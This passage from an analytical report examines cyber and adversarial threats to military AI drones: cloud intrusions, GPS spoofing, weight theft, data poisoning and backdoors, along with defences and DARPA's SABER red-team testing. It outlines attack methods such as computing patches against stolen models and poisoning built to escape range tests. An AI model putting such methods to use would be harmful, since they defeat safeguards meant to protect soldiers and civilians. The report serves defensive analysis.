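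The contractor running the platform may also have changed during those months. Reuters says that Leidos took over from SAIC in 2025, but a Leidos spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it did so in May, apparently May 2026. If the later date is right, the intruders got in while SAIC ran the platform and were still there when Leidos took over. A handover can make unusual activity harder to recognise, but neither report attributes the delay to it.

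The claim that the hackers reached no classified or mission-critical systems comes from one person, who spoke to the Associated Press anonymously, called the breach a minor nuisance and said the Pentagon's cyber defence command had dealt with the threat. The Air Force would not comment on the platform. The claim may still be true, since the military keeps its classified networks separate and an intruder who could reach an application may not have opened it. But it is hard to judge without knowing whether "mission-critical" includes the radar and munitions applications.

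Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole anything. Taylar Rajic of CSIS told DefenseScoop that even personnel and logistics data would be useful to an adversary. Lists of which bases hold which missiles, for example, could reveal preparations for war even if none of the lists were secret.

The response also caused problems. The Air Force paused moves of office software to Cloud One, and its staff could not update applications already there while companies across the industry were disclosing serious flaws. GAO's 2018 report gives an example of the harm such a delay can cause. The credit agency Equifax had not installed a fix available in March 2017, and by mid-May attackers had used the flaw to reach the data of more than 145 million people.

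None of these reports mentions training data or AI models. An intruder who controlled a cloud platform where developers stored both could copy the data, change its labels or replace a finished model. The breach makes such an attack more plausible because it shows that intruders can remain undetected in a major military cloud for months, longer than Ukrainian developers usually wait before retraining a model. Experts told Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, that the requirements of zero trust keep changing, so the military cannot achieve it once and for all.

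### Ten times as many unknown flaws

Two months before the breach became public, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the Pentagon's networks, warned that they were in "potential peril". According to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026), he said in a speech that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades and that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which no fix exists yet, had grown "by a factor of ten".

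Stanton was particularly concerned about minor flaws. Defenders used to concentrate on critical ones, but attackers can now use AI to combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. One flaw might reveal a user name, a second might let that user write a file, and a third might let the attacker run it. There are 720 possible sequences of three flaws in a system with 10 minor flaws, and 970,200 in a system with 100. Nearly all of them fail, and testing them by hand would be hopeless, but software can rule out the failures quickly.

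Stanton gave no count or starting date for the tenfold increase. The increase may partly reflect better searching, because AI also helps defenders find flaws that have existed for years. Finding these flaws helps defenders if they can install fixes before attackers exploit them, which was difficult on Cloud One. Chaillan and Rajic thought the Cloud One hackers probably had not needed AI.

Automatic defence can also endanger troops. Stanton described an infantryman in a firefight who depends on a radio connected to the network. If an AI agent changed a setting to stop an intruder and cut off that radio, it would help the enemy. He would not let people use such agents on his network unless they understood what the agents were doing.

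### Jamming, false positions and hijacked drones

An attacker can also interfere with a drone through the signals it receives, without breaking into its software. Satellite navigation is easy to jam because its signals are faint after travelling some 20,000 kilometres. Received power falls with the square of the distance. If a navigation satellite is equivalent to a 500-watt transmitter pointed at the Earth, the signal from a one-watt jammer one kilometre away is about 800,000 times as strong at the receiver.

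Jamming has sharply reduced the accuracy of some weapons in Ukraine. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a US House subcommittee in 2024 that the Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets 70% of the time at first but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. His figures came from battlefield experience rather than a controlled test, and other conditions may have changed too.

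Spoofing is more precise. A receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive, and a timing error of a millionth of a second changes a measured distance by 300 metres. An attacker first sends copies that match the real signals, makes them slightly stronger so that the receiver follows them, and then gradually shifts their timing. The drone's software still works as its developers intended, but it uses false positions.

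In 2012, a team led by Todd Humphreys used false GPS signals to mislead a small helicopter drone at White Sands in New Mexico. The signals made the hovering drone calculate that it was rising, so its autopilot made it descend. A safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground. The drone used unencrypted civilian signals. Military signals are much harder to forge, although an enemy can still jam them.

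The most famous alleged hack of a military drone in the field remains disputed. In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 spy drone. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's control link and then used false satellite signals to make it land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. The drone's condition is consistent with a controlled landing but does not prove what caused it.

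Hijacking means taking over the control link. In 2013, the security researcher Samy Kamkar built a drone that found Parrot hobby drones by their Wi-Fi, disconnected their owners and took control. This worked because the Wi-Fi link had no protection, so it is weak evidence about encrypted military links. But militaries have also left links unprotected. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009 that militants in Iraq had used $26 software to record unencrypted live video from American Predator drones. There was no sign that they could steer the drones.

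### What autonomy removes and what it adds

Autonomy makes a drone less dependent on its radio link, but it does not help equally against every attack:

| Attack | Drone flown by a pilot | Drone that finds and attacks targets alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | Often ends the mission | Has little effect after launch |
| Sending false satellite positions | May mislead the autopilot, but the pilot may notice from the video | May mislead the drone unless it also navigates by camera, and nobody may notice |
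| Taking over the control link | Possible if the link is badly protected | Impossible if the drone has no link |
| Altering the software before launch | Can disable or misdirect the drone | Can also change what the drone attacks |

Many drones fall between the two columns because developers design them to keep a link for as long as it works, and that link remains open to attack. Removing it would also prevent the operator from calling the drone back, for example when a bus drives into the target area.

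Autonomy shifts some of the risk of interference from the flight to the preparation before it. A drone that navigates by camera compares the ground below with stored images. An enemy can't jam that comparison by radio, but an intruder who shifts the stored map by 300 metres could send the drone 300 metres off course without transmitting anything. No such attack has been publicly reported. It would require access before launch, which is usually much harder to get than a place within range of a jammer, so autonomy can still make the drone safer from interference overall.

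A successful hack may also affect more drones than jamming does. A jammer affects the drones near it, which may recover when they leave the area, but an altered map or model could affect every drone that received the same file, including those hundreds of kilometres from the front.

### Attacks on drone makers and their updates

Manufacturers and programmers are attractive targets for hackers because they send software to many drones. Much of this software is firmware, which controls a device's hardware. The clearest wartime example of an attack that reached many devices through one source involved satellite modems. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers entered a network that managed modems for the American company Viasat and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe stopped working. The commands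 had a legitimate form, so the attackers did not need to find a flaw in each modem.

Hackers have also targeted drone software. Russian forces use firmware called "1001" to adapt commercial drones made by the Chinese company DJI for combat. In July 2025, its developers said that hackers had disrupted the servers used to distribute it. They reported no sign that the hackers had changed the firmware, though they had an obvious reason to reassure their users. If they were right, the attack delayed the preparation of new drones but did not affect those already in use.

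The same month, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that it and allied hackers had broken into the Russian drone maker Gaskar and destroyed more than 47 terabytes of data. This was the attackers' own account, and the amount of data is a poor measure of the damage, because losing the only copy of a control program could stop a production line, while losing old video might hardly matter.

These cases involved disruption and destruction, which victims tend to notice quickly. A hidden change to a model could last longer but would be harder to make, because the attacker would have to replace the file, keep the drone working in ordinary tests and get past any check on where the update came from. Frequent retraining gives an attacker more updates to intercept, but the next clean model may overwrite the altered one unless the attacker still has access.

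Hackers may find it easier to reach autonomous weapons through small manufacturers. In 2013, hackers reached the payment system of the American retailer Target through a company that maintained its refrigeration and heating. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, GAO uses the case to show the danger of putting unrelated systems on one network. Hackers could similarly reach a drone maker with good security through a firm that supplies its cameras or repairs its test equipment.

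### What a captured drone gives away

An enemy that recovers a drone can examine its computer without hacking it remotely. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that the AI in recovered Russian V2U drones ran on a small Chinese computer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor. Ukraine learned from this how much computing power the model had and which public software tools could run on it. The report did not show that Ukraine had obtained the model weights.

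A small object detector with 3 million weights, stored as 8-bit numbers, takes up 3 megabytes, about as much as a phone photo. If the drone's memory is not encrypted, copying the weights may take seconds. Encryption makes this much harder, but a drone that flies alone has to decrypt its own model, so the key, or something that can produce it, has to be on board.

An attacker may also be able to read the model while it runs. Smith and Ingram describe the Hermes attack, a 2021 experiment in which researchers recorded unencrypted traffic between a computer's main processor and its graphics processor and used it to rebuild entire models that were as accurate as the originals. The attack required physical access, which someone who has captured a drone would have. But many small AI computers, including the Jetson, combine both processors on one chip, so the attacker would have to intercept the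 data somewhere else. The captured drone would also have to be in working condition, and a drone that explodes on its target leaves little to study.

An enemy that has the model's weights can mount a white-box attack, testing against the model itself instead of a stand-in. It can try thousands of nets, paints and patterns in software, then make only the few that work. The advantage over a black-box attack was small in RAND's test on tiny images, but it may be larger for printed patterns, which transferred very unevenly between models in simulation.

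The rest of the drone's software may be just as useful to an enemy. It contains the confidence threshold and the tracking rules, such as whether the drone needs several detections in a row before it locks on. An enemy who knows that it needs three in a row could look for camouflage that interrupts detection every second frame instead of trying to hide a truck completely. The physical limits on distance and angle would still apply.

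The weights may also reveal something about the training data. Smith and Ingram report that researchers have reconstructed recognisable faces from face recognition models. A vehicle detector would probably reveal less, because it learns what thousands of trucks have in common rather than how to tell one truck from another. The enemy could learn more by running its own photographs through the captured model and noting which vehicles it misses.

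If Ukrainian developers retrain a detector within weeks, a pattern computed for the stolen model may fail on the new version. It may also keep working, because developers often start each version from the same base model and add to the same data. Musser and colleagues point out that attacks may not transfer well when an organisation runs many locally adapted versions of a model, so one captured drone would endanger such a fleet less than one in which every drone runs the same version.

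The captor could also reuse the model. Russia, for example, could take the weights of a stolen Ukrainian detector trained to find Russian vehicles and retrain them on pictures of Ukrainian vehicles. Because both armies drive tanks of Soviet design, Russia would have to label fewer pictures than if it trained a detector from scratch.

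## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

Digital signatures and encryption require few resources and let a developer detect a changed image or model file without any loss of accuracy. They offer no protection against a truck painted to fool the camera. Defences against that kind of attack reduce accuracy or require extra labelled images or computing power, and in published tests they have stopped only some attacks.

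### Signing the data

The main official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Much of it relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different code. A developer can store the hash of every training image and recompute it before training to see whether the image has changed.

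An intruder might also replace the stored hashes, so NSA recommends digital signatures. Whoever creates or changes a dataset signs it with a secret key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. NSA also wants developers to record where data came from in a signed database that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. If the database fails verification before training, they should stop and audit it.

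Checking hashes would prevent one cheap attack. Large public image collections are often just lists of web addresses, some of which have expired. An attacker can buy an expired address and put different pictures there. The NSA says this can cost as little as $60, and that comparing hashes at download exposes the switch.

Hashes and signatures take up little storage. At 32 bytes each, hashes for the 5 million frames in Ukraine's Avengers Labs would take up 160 megabytes. A separate quantum-resistant signature for each frame would need about 16 gigabytes. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on sound classifiers, proposes a Merkle tree, which needs only one signature. A program hashes each frame, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The developer signs that final hash, which would change if any frame changed. To check a single frame, a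 user needs about 23 other hashes instead of 5 million.

Keeping the records is harder. Hershkovitz notes that tracking data through a large pipeline produces huge amounts of metadata and needs special infrastructure, and that permanent records can conflict with privacy laws that require deletion. Drone crews would also have to sign their video near the front, where the enemy could capture their signing keys.

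Signatures also cannot show that the original data was trustworthy. In March 2026, security agencies from eight countries issued newer advice, published in New Zealand as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. It points out that a hash only verifies data against its source. If the enemy staged the scene, or a labeller lied before anyone signed the file, the signature will still be valid. The agencies therefore recommend keeping outside data on isolated computers until automated tests have scanned it. They also recommend model files that can hold only numbers, which prevent attackers from hiding instructions in the file and rarely have significant drawbacks.

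Another recommendation is a bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets and software inside a product. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes the G7 countries' attempt to agree on what such a list should contain. If someone finds a backdoor in a public model, an army with good lists can find out which of its drones use it. This would not work if a supplier had renamed the model and concealed its origin.

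Most of these protections are voluntary, but the United States has begun to write binding rules. Section 1512 of the defence law for 2026 orders the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for all its AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders security requirements for contractors against data poisoning, tampering and the theft of model weights. The Pentagon has to weigh the benefits against slower development.

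### Checking labels and filtering images

Someone has to look at a picture to tell whether its label is false. Labelling all 5 million frames a second time would take another 83,000 hours, so a developer might check a random 1%, which takes about 830. If a dishonest labeller has falsified 250 labels, this sample has a 92% chance of containing at least one. But if honest labellers make mistakes on 2% of frames, the sample also contains about 1,000 ordinary errors, and two or three deliberate ones would be hard to distinguish from them.

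Checking every label in the rare classes makes more sense. Rechecking 40 pictures of a new missile launcher takes 40 minutes and protects the class in which an attacker needs the fewest false labels.

According to Hershkovitz, filters such as AutoDetect are cheap and effective against crude attacks. They can also discard rare but valid images. Other methods examine the finished model, for instance by searching for a small pattern that always produces the same answer. Hershkovitz reports that many leading detection methods do little better than chance when attackers have poisoned less than 1% of the data. In a collection of 5 million frames, 250 poisoned ones would be 0.005%, well below that level.

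NSA suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. This advice looks weak, because five months later Souly and colleagues found that a hundred times as much clean data made little difference to a backdoor in a language model. Object detectors may behave differently.

The rule of thumb that a gradual loss of accuracy suggests drift and a sudden loss suggests an attack is unreliable in war. The first snow or a column of tanks with new cages can reduce accuracy overnight, and a backdoor may cause no loss until the enemy shows the trigger.

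### Training without handing over the data

The NSA recommends processing sensitive data in secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a computer that keep data encrypted in memory and let only approved programs use it. Even an intruder with an administrator's account should not be able to read the images. Ukraine's platform has a similar purpose and lets partners train models without downloading the frames. Neither prevents poisoning, because a poisoned image affects training the same way inside an enclave as outside it.

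In federated learning, the data stays with its owners. Suppose Ukraine, Britain and Denmark each hold images of Russian trucks. A coordinator sends all three the same model, and each trains it for a while on its own images and returns the new weights. The coordinator then calculates

*θ* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*n*<sub>*k*</sub> / *n*) *θ*<sub>*k*</sub>

Here *θ*<sub>*k*</sub> are the weights from country *k*, *n*<sub>*k*</sub> is its number of images and *n* is the total. The coordinator sends the average back, and the cycle repeats.

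For a detector with 3 million weights stored as 32-bit numbers, each country sends 12 megabytes and receives another 12 per round, for a total of 2.4 gigabytes over 100 rounds. Defence ministries could exchange this easily, but a front-line unit with a radio link of 100 kilobits a second would need more than two days.

Federated learning also makes poisoning harder to find, because nobody can inspect all the images. If the three countries count equally in the average, a hacker inside one of them can triple the change to that country's model weights, so that the intended change remains at full size after averaging. The coordinator could limit the size of each change, but that would also shrink useful changes from a country with unusual data.

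Privacy methods can make this problem worse. The NSA recommends secure multi-party computation, which would let the countries average their weights without revealing them. The coordinator could not then check one country's weights for signs of tampering. Another method, differential privacy, adds random noise so that the model reveals less about any one image. More noise gives better protection but lowers accuracy.

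### Training on attacked images

The most common way to make a model resist evasion attacks is adversarial training, which means training it on attacked images with correct labels. In symbols, training searches for the weights *θ* that minimise

Σ max<sub>*δ*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

For each image *x*, the program first searches for the permitted change *δ* that causes the largest error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. If the search takes ten steps, training needs about eleven times as much computing as usual.

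The model also tends to get worse at recognising ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or similar design. On unaltered pictures, the hardened models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test. Bunzel estimated some of the ordinary models' scores from related designs, but the average gap was still 4 to 14 points when the designs matched exactly.

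When an attacker could change every pixel slightly, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, the collection that RAND used, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images but splits them into 100 classes instead of ten. This suggests that the loss from robustness is larger when each class has few examples, as is usual with military vehicles. But CIFAR-100 is also a harder task, which may explain part of the difference.

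Protection can make a model much more accurate against attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.6% of clean pictures and 75% of attacked ones. The accuracy of RAND's unprotected model fell to 8% under attack, although the two tests used different models and attacks.

Hardening a detector against patches can cause a much smaller loss of accuracy. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv10 on everyday pictures in which about a quarter of the people carried a computed patch. The detector's average precision for people, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.59 to 0.58 on clean pictures. The loss was probably small because a patch covers only part of a person and the dataset was large.

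But the protection was incomplete. The researchers computed new patches against the hardened detector, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. Plain grey patches reduced precision to about 0.52 by covering part of each person. In the simplest version of the experiment, computed patches reduced it by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at worst. Training on all the earlier patches helped, but Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. Their attacker had full access to the detector, as an enemy might after extracting the weights from a captured drone.

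Both of these studies used large public datasets, but Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, had fewer than 1,000 labelled training images of cars seen from above. To save computing, they pasted patches of random pixels onto the cars instead of calculating the worst patch for each image. They also painted everything outside the bounding boxes black so that the model would learn from the cars rather than their surroundings. A model trained only on such images might learn that anything not black is a car, so they began training on ordinary images and finished on a mixture.

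The method requires no extra labels. The detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on clean images, and under attack it was, in the best case, 0.32 higher than with the strongest earlier defences. Tests with printed patches also showed an improvement. However, confidence does not measure the share of cars found, and the main tests used a fixed camera above a street, where the background and distance change much less than they do for a drone.

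Some defences reduce performance more. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier defence that reduced a detector's precision on clean images by 36%. A developer therefore has to measure the effect on performance for each model and dataset.

### Guarantees with a mathematical proof

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against an attack that the developers did not try. Some other methods do. In randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If a share *p* of the noisy copies gives that answer, no change smaller than

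*R* = *σ* · Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

can alter the result. Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts the share into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 99%, the guarantee covers changes up to 0.58. A patch of only 10 by 10 pixels contains 300 colour values. If it changes each of them by 0.5, the size of the change is 8.7, or 15 times the limit. The guarantee therefore does not cover the patches that an army would use.

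The method is also too slow for a drone. Wang and colleagues say it needs thousands of model runs per frame. Even 1,000 runs would take 33 seconds on a chip that manages 30 a second, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover more than 600 metres in that time. Wang and colleagues also say that ObjectSeeker, a certified defence designed for patches on objects, fails against large or multiple patches.

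Guarantees against poisoning also use voting. Suppose a developer divides the training images among 50 models, and 40 of them classify a vehicle as a truck while 10 classify it as a tank. Each poisoned image belongs to only one model's training data, so it can change at most one vote. An attacker would need at least 15 poisoned images to produce a tie, so 14 cannot change the answer.

This guarantee reduces accuracy because each model trains on only 2% of the data. With the exponent of 0.3 used earlier for the power law, each would make more than three times as many errors as one model trained on everything, although voting would correct some of them. If the collection has 40 pictures of a missile launcher, at least ten of the models would train on none of them.

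### RAND's reserve models and shuffled pixels

Zhang and colleagues tested two other defences on CIFAR-10. The first is meant for an army whose model may be stolen. The army divides its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, deploys one and keeps the others in reserve. If the enemy steals the deployed model, the army switches to another, and the enemy no longer has full knowledge of its target.

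The defence, which divided the training data among three models, made the models weaker. Under a black-box attack, they were right only 10 to 12% of the time, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

By a rough calculation, reserves improve accuracy under attack only if the chance of theft is above about 60 to 80%, assuming the army notices every theft at once. The model trained on all the data kept 8% accuracy after theft, and switching to a reserve would add two to four points. Before a theft, though, the smaller dataset lowers accuracy by six to eight points. Drones often crash in enemy territory, so the risk may be that high, but the enemy can capture the replacement in the same way.

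The second defence rearranged the pixels of every image in a secret order before the model saw them. An attacker who did not know the order could not calculate the right changes, so attacks became much less effective, even if the attacker knew a lot about the model. But shuffling also reduced the model's accuracy by about 20%, because the type of model RAND used recognises objects from the edges and shapes that neighbouring pixels form, and shuffling destroys these patterns. The drone would also have to carry the secret order, so an enemy who captured the drone could look for it.

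### More sensors or more models

Using several sensors can reduce the effect of an attack on one of them, but the result depends on how their detections are combined. Suppose a disguise fools a drone's ordinary camera 40% of the time and, independently, its infrared camera 30% of the time. If the drone reports a truck whenever either camera finds one, it misses 12% of disguised trucks. If both cameras must agree, it misses 58%.

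The rules have the opposite effect on false alarms. If each camera alone gives a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes, the first rule raises this to almost 10%, while the second lowers it to 0.25%. A commander who worries most about hitting civilians would choose the second rule, but it also makes it easier for the enemy to hide.

A second camera adds weight and cost, and developers need training images from both cameras. Its power use may matter less. On a drone that draws 300 watts in flight, another 15 watts for sensors and computing would shorten the flight by about 5%, not counting the effect of the added weight.

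Zhang and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach for a single camera. Software can resize each image and run detectors trained for different scales, because a patch is unlikely to work at every scale. If the results disagree, a person can look at the video. This requires several model runs per frame, so they also propose using a single model that recognises vehicles when they are very small in the image, which would force the enemy to use a much larger patch. They did not test either idea.

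Comparing the outputs of two models can also help detect attacks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) flags an image when the outputs do not match. The paper compares this method with a detector hardened by RobustDet, a form of adversarial training. That detector's mean average precision was only 6.2 under attack, though better training settings might have improved it. A mismatch only warns that something may be wrong, so the drone still has to determine whether there is a truck.

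### Protecting the drone itself

Protecting the drone's files takes little computing. Decrypting a 3-megabyte model takes a fraction of a second, so even a cheap chip can do it once at start-up. Hiding the key from someone who has the drone is harder.

Verified start-up, also called secure boot, prevents a drone from running altered software. The chip contains a public key that nobody can change and uses it to check the signature on the first program, which checks the next one, and so on up to the model. If the check includes the settings file, it would also reveal that an intruder had raised the confidence threshold. The drawback is that a unit that repairs or modifies its own drones cannot run its own software without a valid signature. Some cheap chips also lack secure storage for keys.

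Signed updates apply the same check to new models. The drone should also reject any version older than the one it has, so that an enemy can't reinstall a genuine old model with a known weakness. Anyone who steals the signing key, or changes a model before the developer signs it, can still get a malicious update accepted.

Fast updates limit how long a successful attack keeps working. In one case, retraining restored a radar detector's score against reflectors. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an army needs days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to distribute it as software. Noticing the attack may take longer and depends partly on luck. Sending a 3-megabyte model to one drone at the front would take eight minutes over a 50-kilobit-per-second link, and a drone that misses the transmission stays vulnerable to the attack.

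Erasing a drone's model on capture is meant to keep it from the enemy. NSA recommends cryptographic erasure for old drives, in which the owner destroys the encryption key instead of overwriting all the data. A drone could do this almost instantly, but it would first have to detect that it had been captured. If it erased the key whenever it lost its radio link, a jammer could disable it just when it most needed the model. A simpler design is to load the key before take-off into memory that loses its contents without power. A crash that disconnects the battery then erases the key, but so does a brief power failure in flight.

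The drone also needs a safe response when something goes wrong. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) notes that developers cannot test every possible backdoor trigger, and therefore recommends software that monitors the model during use and acts if performance falls. For an armed drone, the safest action is usually to break off the attack. An enemy could then protect a truck without hiding it, by putting a strange pattern on the roof that makes every drone turn away.

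Human confirmation works well against false detections if the person has a clear picture and enough time. It does not help with trucks that the detector misses, because nobody is asked to confirm them. Maven might produce a thousand false detections over an area of 10 by 10 kilometres, and rejecting them at five seconds each would take 83 minutes. For a drone, confirmation also requires a working link. An operator can approve the target before the drone enters a jammed area, but cannot call off the attack once the drone is inside it.

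### A design choice for the truck-finding drone

Suppose a small team has 10,000 labelled images, one training computer and a drone chip that can run its detector 30 times a second. The team can train the detector in three ways. The numbers below are invented, but the drops in accuracy on ordinary trucks are within the range researchers have measured.

| Training method | Time for one training run | Ordinary trucks found | Trucks with an adversarial pattern found |
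|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 10 hours | 80% | 30% |
| Random patches added | 30 hours | 78% | 45% |
| Worst patch computed for each image | 110 hours | 72% | 55% |

The best choice depends on what share of enemy trucks carry an effective pattern. If fewer than about 12% do, ordinary training finds the most trucks overall. Between 12% and 38%, random patches are best, and above 38%, computed patches are.

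More data could remove the conflict, but the team would have to collect and label it. If errors follow the same power law as before, the third method would need about 31,000 images to find 80% of ordinary trucks. Labelling the extra 21,000 would take one person almost nine weeks at one minute per image.

Computing power also limits which protections are practical. In a week, the training computer can complete 16 ordinary runs or five with random patches, but only one with computed patches. A team that needs to respond quickly to new nets and cages may prefer the faster methods. Running a second model on the drone to check the first would halve the frame rate to 15 frames a second. At 20 metres a second, the drone would fly 1.3 metres between frames, which is good enough for finding a truck but makes the final steering less precise.

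No public report shows that Russian trucks carry computed patterns, so a detector with ordinary training would probably find the most trucks today. But the enemy can start using such patterns after capturing a drone and testing its detector. Training with random patches is a reasonable precaution, because it would lower the share of trucks found by two percentage points if no trucks carry patterns and raise it by 15 points if all of them do.

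## How is the security of military AI tested before use?

The US military tests weapons against hacking in six stages, but in 2025 it had no complete equivalent for attacks on machine-learning models. DARPA is trying to develop one through its SABER programme. It plans realistic attacks on a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone but has not published any results. US policy requires testing how autonomous weapons perform under enemy attack. The Pentagon office that checks such tests lost most of its civilian posts in 2025, although it had regained some by January 2026.

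### Six stages of testing against hackers

The six stages come from a Pentagon guidebook of 2020. The first four take place mainly during developmental testing, when engineers check whether a weapon meets its specifications and can still change it fairly easily. The last two are part of operational testing, in which troops use the weapon in conditions close to combat. Bastian, who was managing SABER, compared the stages in March 2025 with what the Pentagon was doing about attacks on AI:

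| Stage | What testers do about hacking | Equivalent for attacks on AI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | List what the weapon has to protect | Concepts only |
| 2. Attack surface | Map the places where an attacker could get in | Concepts only |
| 3. Cooperative search for flaws | Look for flaws together with the developers | Tests of isolated parts |
| 4. Adversarial developmental test | Attack the weapon as an enemy would, while engineers can still change it | None |
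| 5. Cooperative penetration assessment | Examine the weapon openly in its operational setting | None |
| 6. Adversarial assessment | Attack the weapon while troops use it on a realistic mission | None |

In a cooperative stage, the developers of a truck-finding drone would give the testers documents and passwords so that they could find many flaws quickly. In an adversarial stage, a red team would have to break in without that help, perhaps through a maintenance laptop. This stage also shows whether the troops notice the attack and can still complete their mission.

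Testers could examine an AI detector in a laboratory, but they had no established way to attack it inside a working weapon. Bastian also found that the Pentagon had no suitable test ground, tools or attack procedures for this work, and no guidelines for certifying testers.

### Why a faulty model can pass

Testers can find an unchanged default password at any point in a test, but a backdoor in a model has no effect until someone presents the input that triggers it.

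A National Academies committee that examined this problem for the Air Force in 2023 concluded that ordinary tests on images held back from training can reveal an attack that lowers a model's general performance below the required level. But testers cannot try every possible backdoor trigger. If the trigger were a grid of 16 squares, each in one of eight colours, there would be about 280 trillion possible patterns, and a computer that checked 10,000 images a second would need almost 900 years to try each one once. Testers can search more efficiently than this, but the enemy could also choose other kinds of trigger, such as a stripe, a mug or a certain kind of net.

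The committee also wanted testers to check the monitoring software it recommended for models in use. They would simulate a backdoor attack that makes the model fail and see whether the monitor detected it. This test shows whether the monitor works, but not whether the real model has a backdoor. Monitors are also easier to build for some failures than for others. If a drone's detector misses a truck, the monitor needs another source of information to catch the error.

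The test images need protection too. An intruder who can alter them could remove the situations in which a poisoned model fails. An intruder who can only view them may still learn which conditions the testers left out, and the committee warned that this could help an enemy defeat a system that had passed all its tests.

Attackers can also design poisoning that tests at military ranges would miss. In the call for proposals for SABER, Bastian gives the example of corrupted training data that makes a model worse in one environment while it still performs well on test ranges. A drone might then find every truck at a desert range but miss trucks in a birch forest. Testers might never see the failure, and if they did, they would probably attribute it to distribution shift.

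Even without an attacker, a good test result is limited evidence of how a system will perform in use. If a detector finds all 300 trucks in a test, the testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of trucks under the same conditions, but they learn little about trucks under a new kind of net. The result also applies only to the weights they tested, which Ukrainian developers may replace within weeks. The committee saw a related conflict in network design, where separating training data from operational networks removes some routes for attackers but slows down updates based on new battlefield data.

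The committee thought that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's protected systems, and that ordinary hacking might be the larger risk. But it acknowledged that an attack computed on an accessible model may transfer to a protected one, as the patterned-umbrella attack later did to three commercial drones. Its conclusion about access is also more convincing for an aircraft that returns to a guarded base than for a cheap drone that crashes behind enemy lines.

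The committee was more critical of the research on defences, finding that standard image collections are inadequate for simulating operational attacks and that defences trained on known attacks do not work against new ones. It therefore wanted testers to work closely with red teams, who would discover attacks that the testers could add to routine checks.

### SABER's planned attacks on a vehicle and a drone

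DARPA's SABER programme starts from the premise that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. According to its web page, *SABER*, the security risks of AI on the battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown". The programme's call for proposals treats the success rates of laboratory attacks as an upper limit, because researchers usually control the input and often have the model's weights. It is not known whether attacks in the field come close to that limit.

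Bastian told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". SABER's red team can attack the whole path from sensor to weapon, combining physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare methods. For example, it might break into a server to find out which public model a drone's detector is based on, compute a patch to fool that model, print it on glare-resistant material and put it on a truck. It could then jam the drone's radio link so that the operator could not correct the detector's mistake.

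The red team's attacks count only if they affect the AI. The team may hack into a vehicle to change the AI's model weights, but it may not take over the steering directly, because the Pentagon already has tests for that kind of attack.

The rules on access are stricter than in most laboratory studies. The red team gets no passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model weights before the attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last presumably giving even less information than black-box. The comparison could show how much secrecy protects a real vehicle, which RAND's experiment on tiny pictures could not.

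The exercises also include a working system for retraining the models. DARPA says it will test poisoned data pipelines, but does not guarantee that the defenders will train on the images the red team has corrupted. That uncertainty makes the test more realistic than poisoning studies in which researchers put corrupted images directly into the training set.

In the first exercise, an autonomous ground vehicle has to drive across rough terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The vehicle will probably have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. One bidder assumed in a question that the vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, but DARPA did not confirm this in its answer. If the bidder was right, the red team should face a fairly mature system, because DARPA says RACER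 has held its eighth and final experiment, at Fort Irwin in California.

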